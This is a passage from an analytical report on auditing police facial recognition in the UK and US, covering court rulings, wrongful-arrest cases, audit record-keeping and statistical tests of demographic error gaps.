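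The court dismissed that claim on 21 April 2026, holding that the policy's rules on why, where and against whom the police may use the technology were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the court was not judging the merits of facial recognition. The claimants also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Carlo's organisation is raising money for an appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

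Under the new policy, a stop must not follow automatically from an alert, and an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. The policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to adjudication and a risk assessment. It therefore partly formalises the presumption that Fussey and Murray observed, although officers are supposed to adjudicate first.

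The judgment also contains rare figures on how well officers adjudicate alerts today. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025, the Met had 12 false alerts, and officers did not engage with the person in four of them. If the other eight all led to a stop, officers acted on two-thirds of the wrong matches, compared with 47% in 2018 and 2019. Twelve cases are too few to show that operators have got worse. The matches they see have also become harder to judge, because the Met has raised its threshold in steps, from 0.55 in the trials to 0.64 since July 2024. But the figures provide no evidence that operators have become better at catching the software's mistakes. Wrong stops have become rarer because the system produces far fewer wrong alerts.

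Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* reports that the Met responded to the ruling by pointing out that trained officers review every alert and that none of the previous year's 12 false alerts led to an arrest. Arrests are a poor measure of the harm from false alerts, since Thompson wasn't arrested either.

### A procedure for measuring adjudication

A force can measure its operators' performance by keeping one record for each alert. Totals for a whole deployment aren't enough. The table lists what to record, with two more checks in the last rows.

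| Record or check | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score, and whether the operator could see it | Whether a higher threshold would do the operators' work, and whether high scores sway them | Very little, if the product logs scores |
| Each person's decision, reason and degree of confidence | Overrides, disagreements, and doubts that did not prevent a stop | A few seconds at the busiest moment |
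| Times of the alert, the decision, the radio message and the stop | Stops begun before adjudication ended, and the effect of haste or long quiet spells | Little for the software's own times; the rest need radio logs or body-worn video |
| Outcome, including people lost, released or never identified | Precision after adjudication, and stops of innocent people that led to no arrest | A short form for each stop |
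| Later review of rejected matches by specialist examiners | Correct matches that operators threw away | Examiners' time, and keeping the images until they finish |
| Known wrong matches inserted among the real alerts | The share of wrong matches that operators override | Planning, volunteers, and some risk to the public |

A force should test its forms before relying on them. South Wales Police counted 173 correct alerts at the Champions League final, but the Cardiff researchers, using system data and operators' logbooks, found that operators had judged only 78 matches credible over the same four days. The researchers attributed the differences between their outcome data and the force's to poor data in the logbooks, which the force has since redesigned.

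If a system rarely makes mistakes, inserting wrong matches is the only quick way to measure how often officers override them. With 100 wrong matches, the margin of error on the override rate is about 10 percentage points. At the Met's 2026 rate of 17 false alerts in nine and a half months, 100 would take nearly five years to occur naturally. Inserting 100 over those nine and a half months would have added about 3% to the Met operators' workload.

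The inserted matches must be as hard to judge as the real ones, since any operator could reject a pair of different sexes. Evaluators could search a large custody database for strangers who resemble their recruits and keep only the pairs that score above the live threshold. Thompson's case suggests they could also enrol one sibling on the watchlist and have the other walk past the camera.

A test should not lead officers to stop a stranger. A supervisor can prevent this by cancelling the alert as soon as the operator accepts it, but this measures only the decision on screen. Alternatively, the force can use people who have agreed to be stopped, which also tests the officers in the street but takes up their time. Operators should know that the force runs such tests, but not when. Because the tests expose operators to more wrong matches, they may make them more alert than usual, so the measured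 override rate could be somewhat too high.

The test also needs correct matches, because an operator who rejected every match would catch all the wrong ones. A seeded test supplies them with almost no extra work, since its recruits are already on the watchlist and the force need only record whether operators accept their matches. Even a small rate of wrong overrides matters when nearly all alerts are correct. If operators had caught a third of the Met's 17 false alerts in 2026 and wrongly rejected 1% of its 2,861 other alerts, they would have spared about six people a needless stop and let about 29 wanted people go.

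## Auditing photo searches by US and UK police

Many retrospective systems, unlike live ones, have no threshold and return the most similar faces in the database, however poor the resemblance. If the person in the CCTV image isn't in the database, the police get a list of other people. The false positive identification rate, as defined for live cameras, is then 100%, which is not a useful measure of the product. The harm depends on whether an examiner picks somebody from the list and what detectives do with the name.

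Recent US evidence on police photo searches comes mostly from audits, disclosures, news investigations and court cases. Nobody appears to have published a controlled field trial in which evaluators knew the right answers and followed what American detectives did with the results. The known wrongful arrests prove that searches can put innocent people in jail, and often reveal how, but they can't establish how common such arrests are, whether they are increasing, or whether one department does better than another.

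The closest thing to an exception is a test of the software alone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, reported in 2016 that the FBI had tested its search system on people known to be in the database. The right person appeared in a list of 50 candidates 86% of the time. The FBI had not tested shorter lists, although police could ask for as few as two faces. It also had not measured false positives, arguing that the system supplied leads rather than identifications.

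### How a list of faces becomes a wrong lead

The FBI measured a hit rate, which is how often a search lists the right person when that person is in the database. A longer list can raise the hit rate but never lower it. At most one person on the list is the one the police want, so even a perfect search that returns 50 different people includes 49 wrong ones.

To find out how many leads are wrong, an evaluator needs three more numbers. Let *d* be the share of searches in which the person sought is in the database, and *h* the hit rate. Let *k* be the share of lists containing the right person from which the examiner picks that person, and *w* the share of lists without the right person from which the examiner picks somebody anyway. If examiners never pick a wrong face when the right one is on the list,

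share of leads that are wrong = (1 − *d* × *h*) × *w* / (*d* × *h* × *k* + (1 − *d* × *h*) × *w*).

The invented figures below are for 1,000 searches with a hit rate of 80% and examiners who pick the right person from 90% of the lists that include them.

| Person sought is in the database | Examiner picks someone from a list without that person | Right leads | Wrong leads | Share of leads that are wrong |
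|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 360 | 60 | 14% |
| 50% | 30% | 360 | 180 | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 144 | 84 | 37% |
| 20% | 30% | 144 | 252 | 64% |

The software is equally good in every row. A rate of 30% is plausible for unskilled examiners, since in White and colleagues' experiment, students choosing from lists of eight faces were wrong more than half the time.

Repeated searches raise the chance of a wrong lead. If an examiner has a 10% chance of picking an innocent person from each list, and detectives try five different stills of someone who isn't in the database, the chance of at least one wrong lead is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, assuming the five attempts are independent, which they won't quite be. Audit records that include only the final search would not show this added risk.

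Detectives can also search with a photograph of someone other than the suspect, a use that suppliers' accuracy figures don't cover. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2019 that New York detectives had got no useful results from a pixelated image of a man suspected of stealing beer. Someone thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson, chose a candidate from the results and arrested him.

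A threshold would keep some of these lists empty, but police would also lose leads. UK police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the Police National Database to reduce differences in error rates between demographic groups. The Guardian reported that the share of searches producing a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change. These percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct.

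### New York's audit

The New York Police Department (NYPD) has used facial recognition since 2011, and for a while it published unusually useful totals. Then-commissioner James O'Neill wrote in 2019 that detectives had made 7,024 requests in 2018, which produced 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests. The department has also long cited a search from August 2019 that took about an hour to identify a man who had left rice cookers resembling bombs in the subway.

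Those totals put only loose limits on the error rate. Suppose each arrest came from a separate match and was of the right person. The other 853 matches could all have been wrong, or they could all have been right but detectives lacked the evidence to go further. The share of wrong matches could therefore be anything from 0% to 46%, and higher if some arrests were mistaken.

At a city council hearing in February 2025, council member Tiffany Cabán complained that the facial recognition statistics on the NYPD's website had not changed since 2019, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). The department may once have had better figures. CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, which summarises records that campaign groups obtained, reports that the NYPD stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 after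 finding the error rates too high, but kept using the technology.

New York City's inspector general for the NYPD published an audit on 17 November 2026. It reportedly covers about 26,000 searches, about a third of which no supervisor had checked. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping, though the inspector general found that the department largely complied with the city law on disclosing surveillance technology. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

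A third of the 26,000 searches, more than 8,000, had no recorded check by a supervisor. That is a serious failure of procedure, but it isn't an error rate, because an unchecked search may have produced the right person, the wrong one or nobody. An auditor would want to know whether supervisors skipped the checks or only failed to record them, and whether unchecked searches led to wrong arrests more often than checked ones. If they didn't, the checks may do little to prevent wrong arrests.

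One of the cases behind the audit suggests that there are other weak points. In April 2025 police arrested Trevis Williams over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he said the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. The New York Times reported that the victim had picked him out of a set of photographs after the software suggested him. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case after the defence showed them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. They later dropped it.

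His lawyers at the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, know of seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. These are only the cases that one organisation noticed among its own clients. They wouldn't include someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, or whose lawyer never learned about the search. Most searches also don't end in an arrest, so dividing seven by all 26,000 searches would give a misleading error rate of 0.03%.

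The Legal Aid Society had asked for an investigation in *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter to the inspector general. In one case it raised, a search found no match, and hours later another police unit reported a match, according to the Society's press release (2025). In the release, the Society also objected to the fire department's use of facial recognition. The news site The City had reported that a fire marshal helped the NYPD identify a student protester with Clearview AI, which searches photographs taken from the internet. A log kept by the police department's own facial recognition unit would not include searches like these.

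The NYPD says its safeguards come after the search. Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber testified that facial recognition is never the sole basis for an arrest, that a person always checks the match, and that strict rules govern line-ups, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Improvements and usage of facial recognition technology in NYPD investigations* (2025). The NYPD's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), also requires human review of candidates. In reply to the Legal Aid letter, the department called the technology an "important tool" and said it does not use it to establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*. But Gerber conceded at the hearing that the department had not always followed its surveillance policies perfectly.

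That defence depends largely on the word "sole". Police arrested Williams based on a search and a witness, so they could say they had not relied on the software alone. But the software had picked him because he resembled the man in the video, which made a witness more likely to pick him too. A line-up built from a search result therefore tests the same resemblance again. Evidence such as phone location, a fingerprint or a purchase record doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

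### Detroit's 96% and the Robert Williams settlement

In June 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, told a public meeting that if officers used facial recognition software by itself, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". He added that relying on it alone would break the department's rules. The figure has been widely quoted, but it was Craig's estimate, with no study behind it, and he didn't say what it was a percentage of.

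The figure could mean that 96% of searches fail to produce the right person, which would make the system nearly useless. It could also mean that 96% of the faces on the lists belong to other people. In that case, any search that returns 25 people would have an error rate of at least 96%, even if the right person always came first. Craig probably meant something closer to the first, since he also said that the software alone would leave 95% to 97% of cases unsolved. Either way, the figure can't be compared with error rates from elsewhere.

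Detroit police had by then wrongly arrested Robert Williams (no relation to Trevis Williams). Someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in October 2018, and a state police analyst ran a facial recognition search on a dim still from the security video. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, the search returned 243 photographs, and his old driving licence picture ranked ninth. The analyst chose it, and detectives then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his family.

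The software ranked eight other photographs above Williams's, so a supplier could fairly argue that it had not "identified" him. The analyst identified him, and the contractor's choice made the identification look confirmed. A test of the software alone would not have covered either step.

Detroit police wrongly arrested at least two other people after searches, Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023. After Woodruff sued, Craig's successor, James White, blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. He may be right, but an evaluation of the system as police use it has to include that work.

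The city settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000. Under the agreement, police may not arrest anyone based on a search alone, or put someone in a line-up because of a search without other evidence linking them to the crime. Officers must be trained in the technology's risks, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years. The department said it expected the policy to become a model for other forces.

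The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. This is a good way to look for other people wrongly arrested, as Williams was, because it starts with those the police set out to arrest. But it leaves out every search that ended without a warrant, so it can't produce a hit rate or show how many wrong leads detectives caught in time. The department would need that count of caught leads to prove that its new rules work.

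### New Orleans counted the searches that failed

New Orleans has published far fewer searches than New York, but its records are more informative. The city banned police facial recognition in 2020, allowed it again for serious crimes in 2022, and required the police to report each use to the council. Politico obtained the records for October 2022 to August 2023.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
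| Detectives asked for a search | 19 |
| Cancelled, because police had already identified the suspect | 2 |
| Refused, because the offence did not qualify | 2 |
| Searches completed | 15 |
| No match | 9 |
| Match, later found to be wrong | 3 |
| Match, not found to be wrong | 3 |

Three of the six matches were wrong. With so few matches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so this is a very imprecise estimate of the city's long-run error rate. Still, New Orleans recorded the failures and what became of each match, so it is possible to calculate an error rate, which nobody can do from New York's thousands of searches.

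The nine searches without a match are harder to interpret. If a suspect wasn't in the database, the examiners were right to report no match rather than choose a lookalike. Otherwise, the search missed the suspect. If detectives later identify a suspect some other way, the city could check whether that person was in the database when the search was run.

Politico found that the searches had led to one arrest. Council member JP Morrell, who had opposed bringing the technology back, thought the data had largely proved its critics right. His colleague Eugene Green argued that solving even one crime in ten years would be a success if there was no abuse. They agreed about the counts but disagreed about what would justify the programme.

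But the reports to the council left out much of the police's use of facial recognition, which made it look rare. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans officers had been receiving live alerts for two years from Project NOLA, a private camera network. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, most of which never appeared in the reports. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April while the department reviewed whether they complied with the law.

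### Jacksonville and the meaning of a 93% match

The most recent American cases are wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes them to police treating candidate results as probable cause when the results should have been leads for an independent investigation.

An earlier case from the area shows how a score can encourage this. In August 2024 officers arrested Robert Dillon at his home near Fort Myers for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state. The Jacksonville sheriff's office had run the photo search and reported a 93% match. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

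The chance that two pictures show the same person depends on their similarity score, how many people the software searched, and whether the right person was among them. A score of 93% therefore does not mean a 93% chance that they show the same person. Suppose only one stranger in a million would score 93% or more against a given still. A database of ten million people would contain about ten such strangers, and the top candidate could easily be one of them. Departments could remove the percentage from the report that goes to detectives, or replace it with the number of people searched and a warning that the suspect may not be among them.

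Other US police departments have also skipped the independent investigation, as Jacksonville's did. The Washington Post examined detailed records from 23 departments and reported in January 2025 that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. It counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. The sample included only departments whose records reporters could get, and many others refused to answer questions, so 15 out of 23 isn't an estimate of the national rate. The records do show that written rules against such arrests often fail.

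The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers police use of face recognition too dangerous whether or not the technology is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). An audit can't resolve that objection, but it can test the claim that human checks stop the technology's mistakes.

### The UK inspection and Alvi Choudhury's arrest

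British forces make the same claim. When the Home Office published test results showing bias in the Police National Database's search software, it said in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that police were confident that training and manual safeguards protected the public. In the terms used above, this is a claim that *w* is low, and no test of the software can confirm it.

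Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, in January 2026 over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. He complained to Thames Valley Police and learned a week later that a facial recognition search had flagged him. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* quotes the force's admission that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force still concluded that it had not racially profiled him, because officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest.

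That reply overlooks how the software could have influenced the officers' comparison. The software had selected the face from millions because it resembled the burglar's, and experiments on human face checking suggest that people are more likely to see a match when a computer suggests one. If the software is more likely to suggest a lookalike for some groups than for others, officers who usually agree with it will also make more false matches for those groups. The force could test this by checking how often its officers reject the software's suggestions, and whether that rate differs between groups.

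The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, to examine, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, how forces use these searches. The inspectorate's 2026 findings reportedly cover 291,341 searches, roughly a year's use at the published rate of 25,000 a month. At that volume, even one wrongful arrest per thousand searches would mean about 290 wrongful arrests a year.

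Checking a random sample of searches would be an inefficient way to find out how often they lead to wrongful arrests. If inspectors followed 1,000 searches to the end and found no wrongful arrests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 870 arrests. They would learn more by starting with every arrest that followed a search, as the Detroit audit did, and separately sampling searches that produced no arrest.

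In 2025 the same inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The extra searches should solve some crimes that police would otherwise have given up on. They may also involve more poor images and more suspects who aren't in the database, as in the lower rows of the earlier table. A force that adopts the rule should expect a larger share of its leads to be wrong unless its examiners become more willing to answer "none of these".

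Record-keeping is not yet good enough to tell. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited five forces and found that they complied with the law less well in retrospective searching than in live use, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The ICO told forces to keep clear records of where personal information comes from, how they use it and who receives it, and to get search images from appropriate sources, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO explained that it also wants every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of the database.

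The Home Office said in November 2026 that facial recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, and announced an independent watchdog to oversee its use. The watchdog could ask for separate totals for photo searches and live cameras, and for a count of wrong leads, since the Home Office's figure includes neither.

### What an audit must record

The basic unit should be the attempt, so that five searches for one suspect make five entries under one case number. For each attempt, the police need to keep:

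- the image they searched with, the original it came from, and any editing
- who ran the search, including other agencies acting for the police, and which software version and database they used
- the length of the candidate list, with every rank and score
- the examiner's choice, including "none of these", and the decisions of any second examiner and supervisor
- what detectives did with the name, and what evidence they had before and after they received it
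- how the case ended, and who the person in the image turned out to be, if anyone ever found out

The last entry, whether the match was right, is the hardest to fill in and most often missing. Auditors can't infer it from an arrest or a dropped charge alone, since police can arrest the wrong person and charges may be dropped because witnesses withdraw or evidence goes missing. Auditors should sort leads into right, wrong and unresolved, then calculate the error rate twice, counting the unresolved leads first as right and then as wrong. If the two rates are far apart, the force needs better follow-up before it can say anything about accuracy.

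Searches that produced no lead need the same treatment. When police later identify the suspect by other means, an auditor can check whether that person's photograph was in the database at the time of the search. If it was, either the search missed it or the examiner passed over it, and the saved candidate list shows which. If it wasn't, the examiner was right to choose nobody. Without these cases, police can't estimate *d*, *h* or *w*, and a department whose examiners always pick someone will look more productive than one whose examiners choose nobody when no candidate matches.

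The quickest way to test operators who handle live alerts is to insert known wrong matches, and this also works for photo searches. The force takes images from old cases in which DNA or other strong evidence established who the person was, removes that person's photographs from a copy of the database, and mixes the searches into the examiners' normal work. Any name an examiner returns is then wrong. If examiners' true rate of returning a wrong name is 10%, 200 such searches would measure it with a margin of error of about four percentage points. As with live alerts, a supervisor has to intercept the results, and the test also needs correct matches, so the force should run an equal number of searches with the photographs left in.

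## Testing for differences in error between demographic groups

A system with a low average error rate can still make most of its errors on one demographic group. Evaluators should check FPIR and TPIR separately, because gaps in the two rates harm different people.

If FPIR is higher for one group, its members face more mistaken stops. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false alert can also affect the person in the watchlist photograph, because the police may wrongly record that person as having been near the camera.

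If TPIR is higher for one group, suspects in that group are more likely to be arrested than equally wanted people in other groups. When the watchlist is of missing or vulnerable people, groups with a lower TPIR get less protection. The laboratory generally considers false alerts the more serious problem.

### How the watchlist affects who is wrongly flagged

Software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnicity, which is why the make-up of the database mattered in Grother's example. To put this in a formula, let *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on be the numbers of photographs from each group, and *f*(*g*, 1), *f*(*g*, 2) and so on the false match rates when the software compares a passer-by from group *g* with one photograph from each. While the rates are small,

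FPIR(*g*) ≈ *N*₁ × *f*(*g*, 1) + *N*₂ × *f*(*g*, 2) + …

Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory applied this idea to NEC's NeoFace software. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, started with results from about 178,000 custody photographs, split evenly between six groups. He then rescaled each group's contribution to imitate two realistic watchlists, one with the mix of people the Met arrests and one with the mix South Wales Police arrests. These are his estimated false alert rates at a threshold of 0.56, which is lower than either force's present setting:

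| Person walking past | Met-style list of 10,000 | South Wales-style list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1 in 920 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Black men | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| Asian women | Below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Asian men | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| White women | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| White men | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 32,000 |

The software and threshold were the same for both lists, but Black women had the highest rate with the first and white men with the second, presumably because most of the photographs on the second list were of white men. The individual figures are rough, since only 17 people in the test had false matches at this threshold.

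Essex Police says it does not record the make-up of its watchlists, except in occasional detailed analyses, because it chooses people using crime data and intelligence. This justifies not selecting people by ethnicity, but the force could still count them by ethnicity afterwards.

### The Corsight results by group

The table shows the group results from the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test, measured with its watchlist of about 180,000 photographs. It leaves out 24 recruits of mixed or other ethnicity.

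| Group | Recruits | FPIR at threshold 40 | FPIR at threshold 55 | TPIR at threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 10.24% | 0.83% | 87.8% |
| Black men | 51 | 3.14% | 0.20% | 94.3% |
| Asian women | 53 | 4.34% | 0% | 89.2% |
| Asian men | 45 | 2.00% | 0.22% | 92.4% |
| White women | 82 | 0.24% | 0% | 88.8% |
| White men | 86 | 0.35% | 0% | 86.5% |

At a threshold of 40, Black women set off a false alert on about one walk in ten, and white women on about one in 400. The first rate is 43 times the second, but that ratio is unreliable. The standard error for white women was 0.24 percentage points, the same as the rate itself, which happens when one person causes all of a group's errors. The rate corresponds to one woman setting off false alerts on two of her ten walks. If she had set off only one, the ratio would have been about 85. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger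 than the evidence for its size, since differences this large between the six groups would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests (p < 0.001).

At a setting of 55, which Essex Police uses, three people caused all seven false alerts. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five, and a Black man and an Asian man set off one each. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups (p = 0.47).

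### Why three people give little statistical power

A difference is "not statistically significant" if chance alone could plausibly have produced it, but a large real difference might have produced it too. Which explanation to believe depends on the test's statistical power, the chance that a test of that size would detect a real difference.

Of the 401 recruits, 111 (27.7%) were Black. If everyone were equally likely to set off a false alert, at least two of the three people who did so would be Black about 19% of the time, and all three would be Black about 2% of the time. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the result would count as evidence that Black people were at greater risk only if all three were Black.

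Now suppose that Black people really are five times as likely as others to set off a false alert. The expected share of affected people who are Black is then

(5 × 0.277) / (5 × 0.277 + 0.723) ≈ 0.657,

and the chance that all three are Black is 0.657³, or about 28%. A test with three affected people would therefore miss a fivefold difference about seven times in ten. The last column below repeats the calculation for the other thresholds.

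| Threshold | False alerts | People who set them off | False alerts from Black women | Chance of detecting a fivefold difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 30 | 99% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 16 | 77% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 28% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

This test is simpler than the laboratory's, which compared each person's error rate, but both become less informative as errors become rare. The laboratory found significant differences at thresholds of 50 and below. Black women, who were 15% of the recruits, set off most of the false alerts at every threshold in the table. The four rows overlap, because an alert that clears a high threshold also clears a lower one, so they are not independent evidence. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the differences between groups disappear between thresholds of 50 and 55.

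### The case for calling the system equitable

For a list of 18,000, the laboratory's scaling rule reduces the rate for Black women at a threshold of 55 from 0.83% to about 0.083%, or 1 in 1,200. That is just under the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. But the standard error is also 0.083 percentage points, so a rate one standard error higher would be 0.17%, well over the limit.

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups is inconsequential for the people affected in real use. These are its verdicts on Corsight's software:

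| Threshold | List of 18,000 | List of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Equitable, no significant difference | Equitable, no significant difference |
| 50 | Not equitable, rate for Black women 0.27% | Equitable, rate for Black women 0.027% |
| 40 | Not equitable, rate for Black women 1.02% | Not equitable, rate for Black women 0.103% |

There is a good argument for judging a difference in error rates between groups by its consequences. Any test will show some difference, and even a large ratio between two tiny rates may affect hardly anyone. Mansfield gives the example of the South Wales-style watchlist, where every group's rate was below 1 in 30,000. A difference at that level is unlikely to matter on a given day unless the crowd is larger than about 32,000. A force that rejected such a system because of the ratio might replace it with one that stopped more innocent people from every group.

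The argument is weaker when the laboratory finds no significant difference, because it then passes the system without considering consequences. A small test is therefore easier to pass than a large one. Corsight's software would probably have passed as equitable at any normal setting in a test with 40 recruits. Mansfield's 2023 criteria had the same problem. He accepted a system as equitable if groups did not differ at all, if they did not differ significantly, or if the difference was inconsequential. A system can meet either of the first two conditions because the test collected too little data.

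A stricter standard would require the whole confidence interval for the worst-affected group to fall within the limit. One of the 60 Black women set off false alerts at a threshold of 55, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of Black women who would do so within ten walks is 0.04% to 9%. For an Essex watchlist of about 2,000, the top of that range scales down to 0.1%, and the rate per walk would be lower because few people set off an alert every time. On this evidence, Essex's setting meets the stricter standard, but it would fail with a watchlist of 18,000 because the top of the range would be 0.9%.

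The real rate could also be lower than projected, because the laboratory's test watchlist had equal numbers from each group. According to arrest figures in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Black women made up about 1% of people arrested in the six groups, but 17% of the test watchlist. If the software confused Black women only with each other, a list that matched those arrests would cut their false alert rate to about a sixteenth and raise the rate for white men about fourfold. London's lists will differ from the national pattern, so each force has to do its own calculation.

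### What the Cambridge researchers found

Four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, according to Wilding and Booth. Briefly reports that Black participants accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8%. If the six errors were independent, the chance that four or more would involve Black participants would be about 3%.

The four errors in Chelmsford may not have been independent. Each actor walked past about 12 times, and in the laboratory's test one woman caused five of the seven errors. If a single Black actor caused all four errors in Chelmsford, the result would be almost no evidence about Black people in general. The Cambridge researchers thought the imbalance was unlikely to be due to chance alone, but called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

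Essex Police went further in the other direction. Jennings summarises the Cambridge results as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification", which the researchers' own wording contradicts. The force also tells the public that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people, which is misleading given the laboratory's results at thresholds of 50 and below.

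Cambridge's clearer result was that the system correctly identified Black participants at a higher rate (TPIR), a statistically significant difference. According to Jennings, for every 100 Black people and 100 white people who passed, the system found about ten more of the Black people. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past these cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black, and that this warranted further investigation. One suggested cause is that the developers trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces.

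The laboratory also found that Black men had the highest TPIR and white men the lowest, but did not consider the differences significant. Its test asked whether all six groups could share one TPIR (p = 0.15). Comparing only Black men with white men, using the published standard errors of 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points, gives

(94.3 − 86.5) / √(1.4² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.1,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. This is too favourable to a real difference, because it picks the most extreme of 15 possible pairs after seeing the results. Multiplying by 15, a cautious correction, gives about 0.04, which is still below the usual cut-off. Timing may explain some of the gap, since more Black recruits attended on 28 July, when the system performed best. The laboratory could check by comparing recruits who walked on the same day.

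The two studies may therefore agree more than Essex's account of them suggests. Black participants had a TPIR 3.2 points above white participants in the laboratory's test, compared with about ten points in Chelmsford, but a system that finds nearly everyone has less room for a gap. If the Chelmsford system found 55% of Black participants and 45% of white participants, the odds of being found would be about 1.5 times as high for Black participants. With the same odds ratio and the laboratory's TPIR of 87.6% for white participants, the expected TPIR for Black participants would be about 91%, and the laboratory measured 90.8%.

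The laboratory's results also show that statistical significance can change even when the size of a gap does not. The difference between Black and white recruits was 3.2 points at thresholds of both 55 and 40. The laboratory found a significant difference among all three ethnic groups at 40 (p = 0.043) but not at 55 (p = 0.23), because people's individual results varied less at the lower threshold.

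Essex Police has checked its past deployments and says they show no disparity between groups after an alert, intervention or arrest. Deployment records don't include people the software missed, so the check could show whether officers treated groups differently, but not whether the software found people in some groups more often than others.

### NEC's software and the Met's claim

Mansfield tested NEC's software on the same footage. At a threshold of 0.60, its TPIR was lowest for Black women (83%) and highest for Asian women (91%). The difference between Black women and everyone else was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Corsight's software identified Black recruits as a whole slightly more often than white recruits, while NEC's identified them slightly less often.

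Some of the gaps may come from the camera's position. On the most crowded day, the system found 77% of people shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% of those taller, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones. Women and teenagers are shorter on average, so a crowded street can create a gap by sex or age even if the software is equally good at recognising everyone. Mounting the camera higher might reduce this gap.

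This is how many people set off false alerts against the watchlist of 178,000:

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, less strict face detection | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of walks | 26% | 29% | 45% |

Mansfield found a significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.56 but not at 0.60 or 0.62. The two rows for 0.60 show how unstable small counts are, since changing the face-detection settings changed the group with the largest count from Black to Asian recruits.

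The looser setting produced twelve false alerts from seven people. None of the seven was white, which would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time if everyone had the same risk. All seven were between 21 and 30, and the chance of seven people all falling into the same one of the four age bands is about 1 in 4,000. These calculations were made after seeing the results, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test, but Mansfield's verdict does not show that the errors fell evenly. The age pattern could again come from the watchlist, which had many photographs of people in their twenties.

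Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible, and the Met has cited his study as evidence that its system is free of bias at the settings it uses. Peter Fussey argued in the Guardian in August 2025 that seven false matches among about 400 volunteers were far too few to support such a broad claim. The Met replied that the study had shown which settings avoid bias, and that it uses them.

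The study supports the Met's choice of threshold better than it supports the claim about bias. There were no false alerts at 0.64 in about 4,000 walks, even with a watchlist roughly ten times as long as the Met's, which is good evidence that false alerts are rare. But because there were none at that threshold, the study can't show who would be affected when they do occur.

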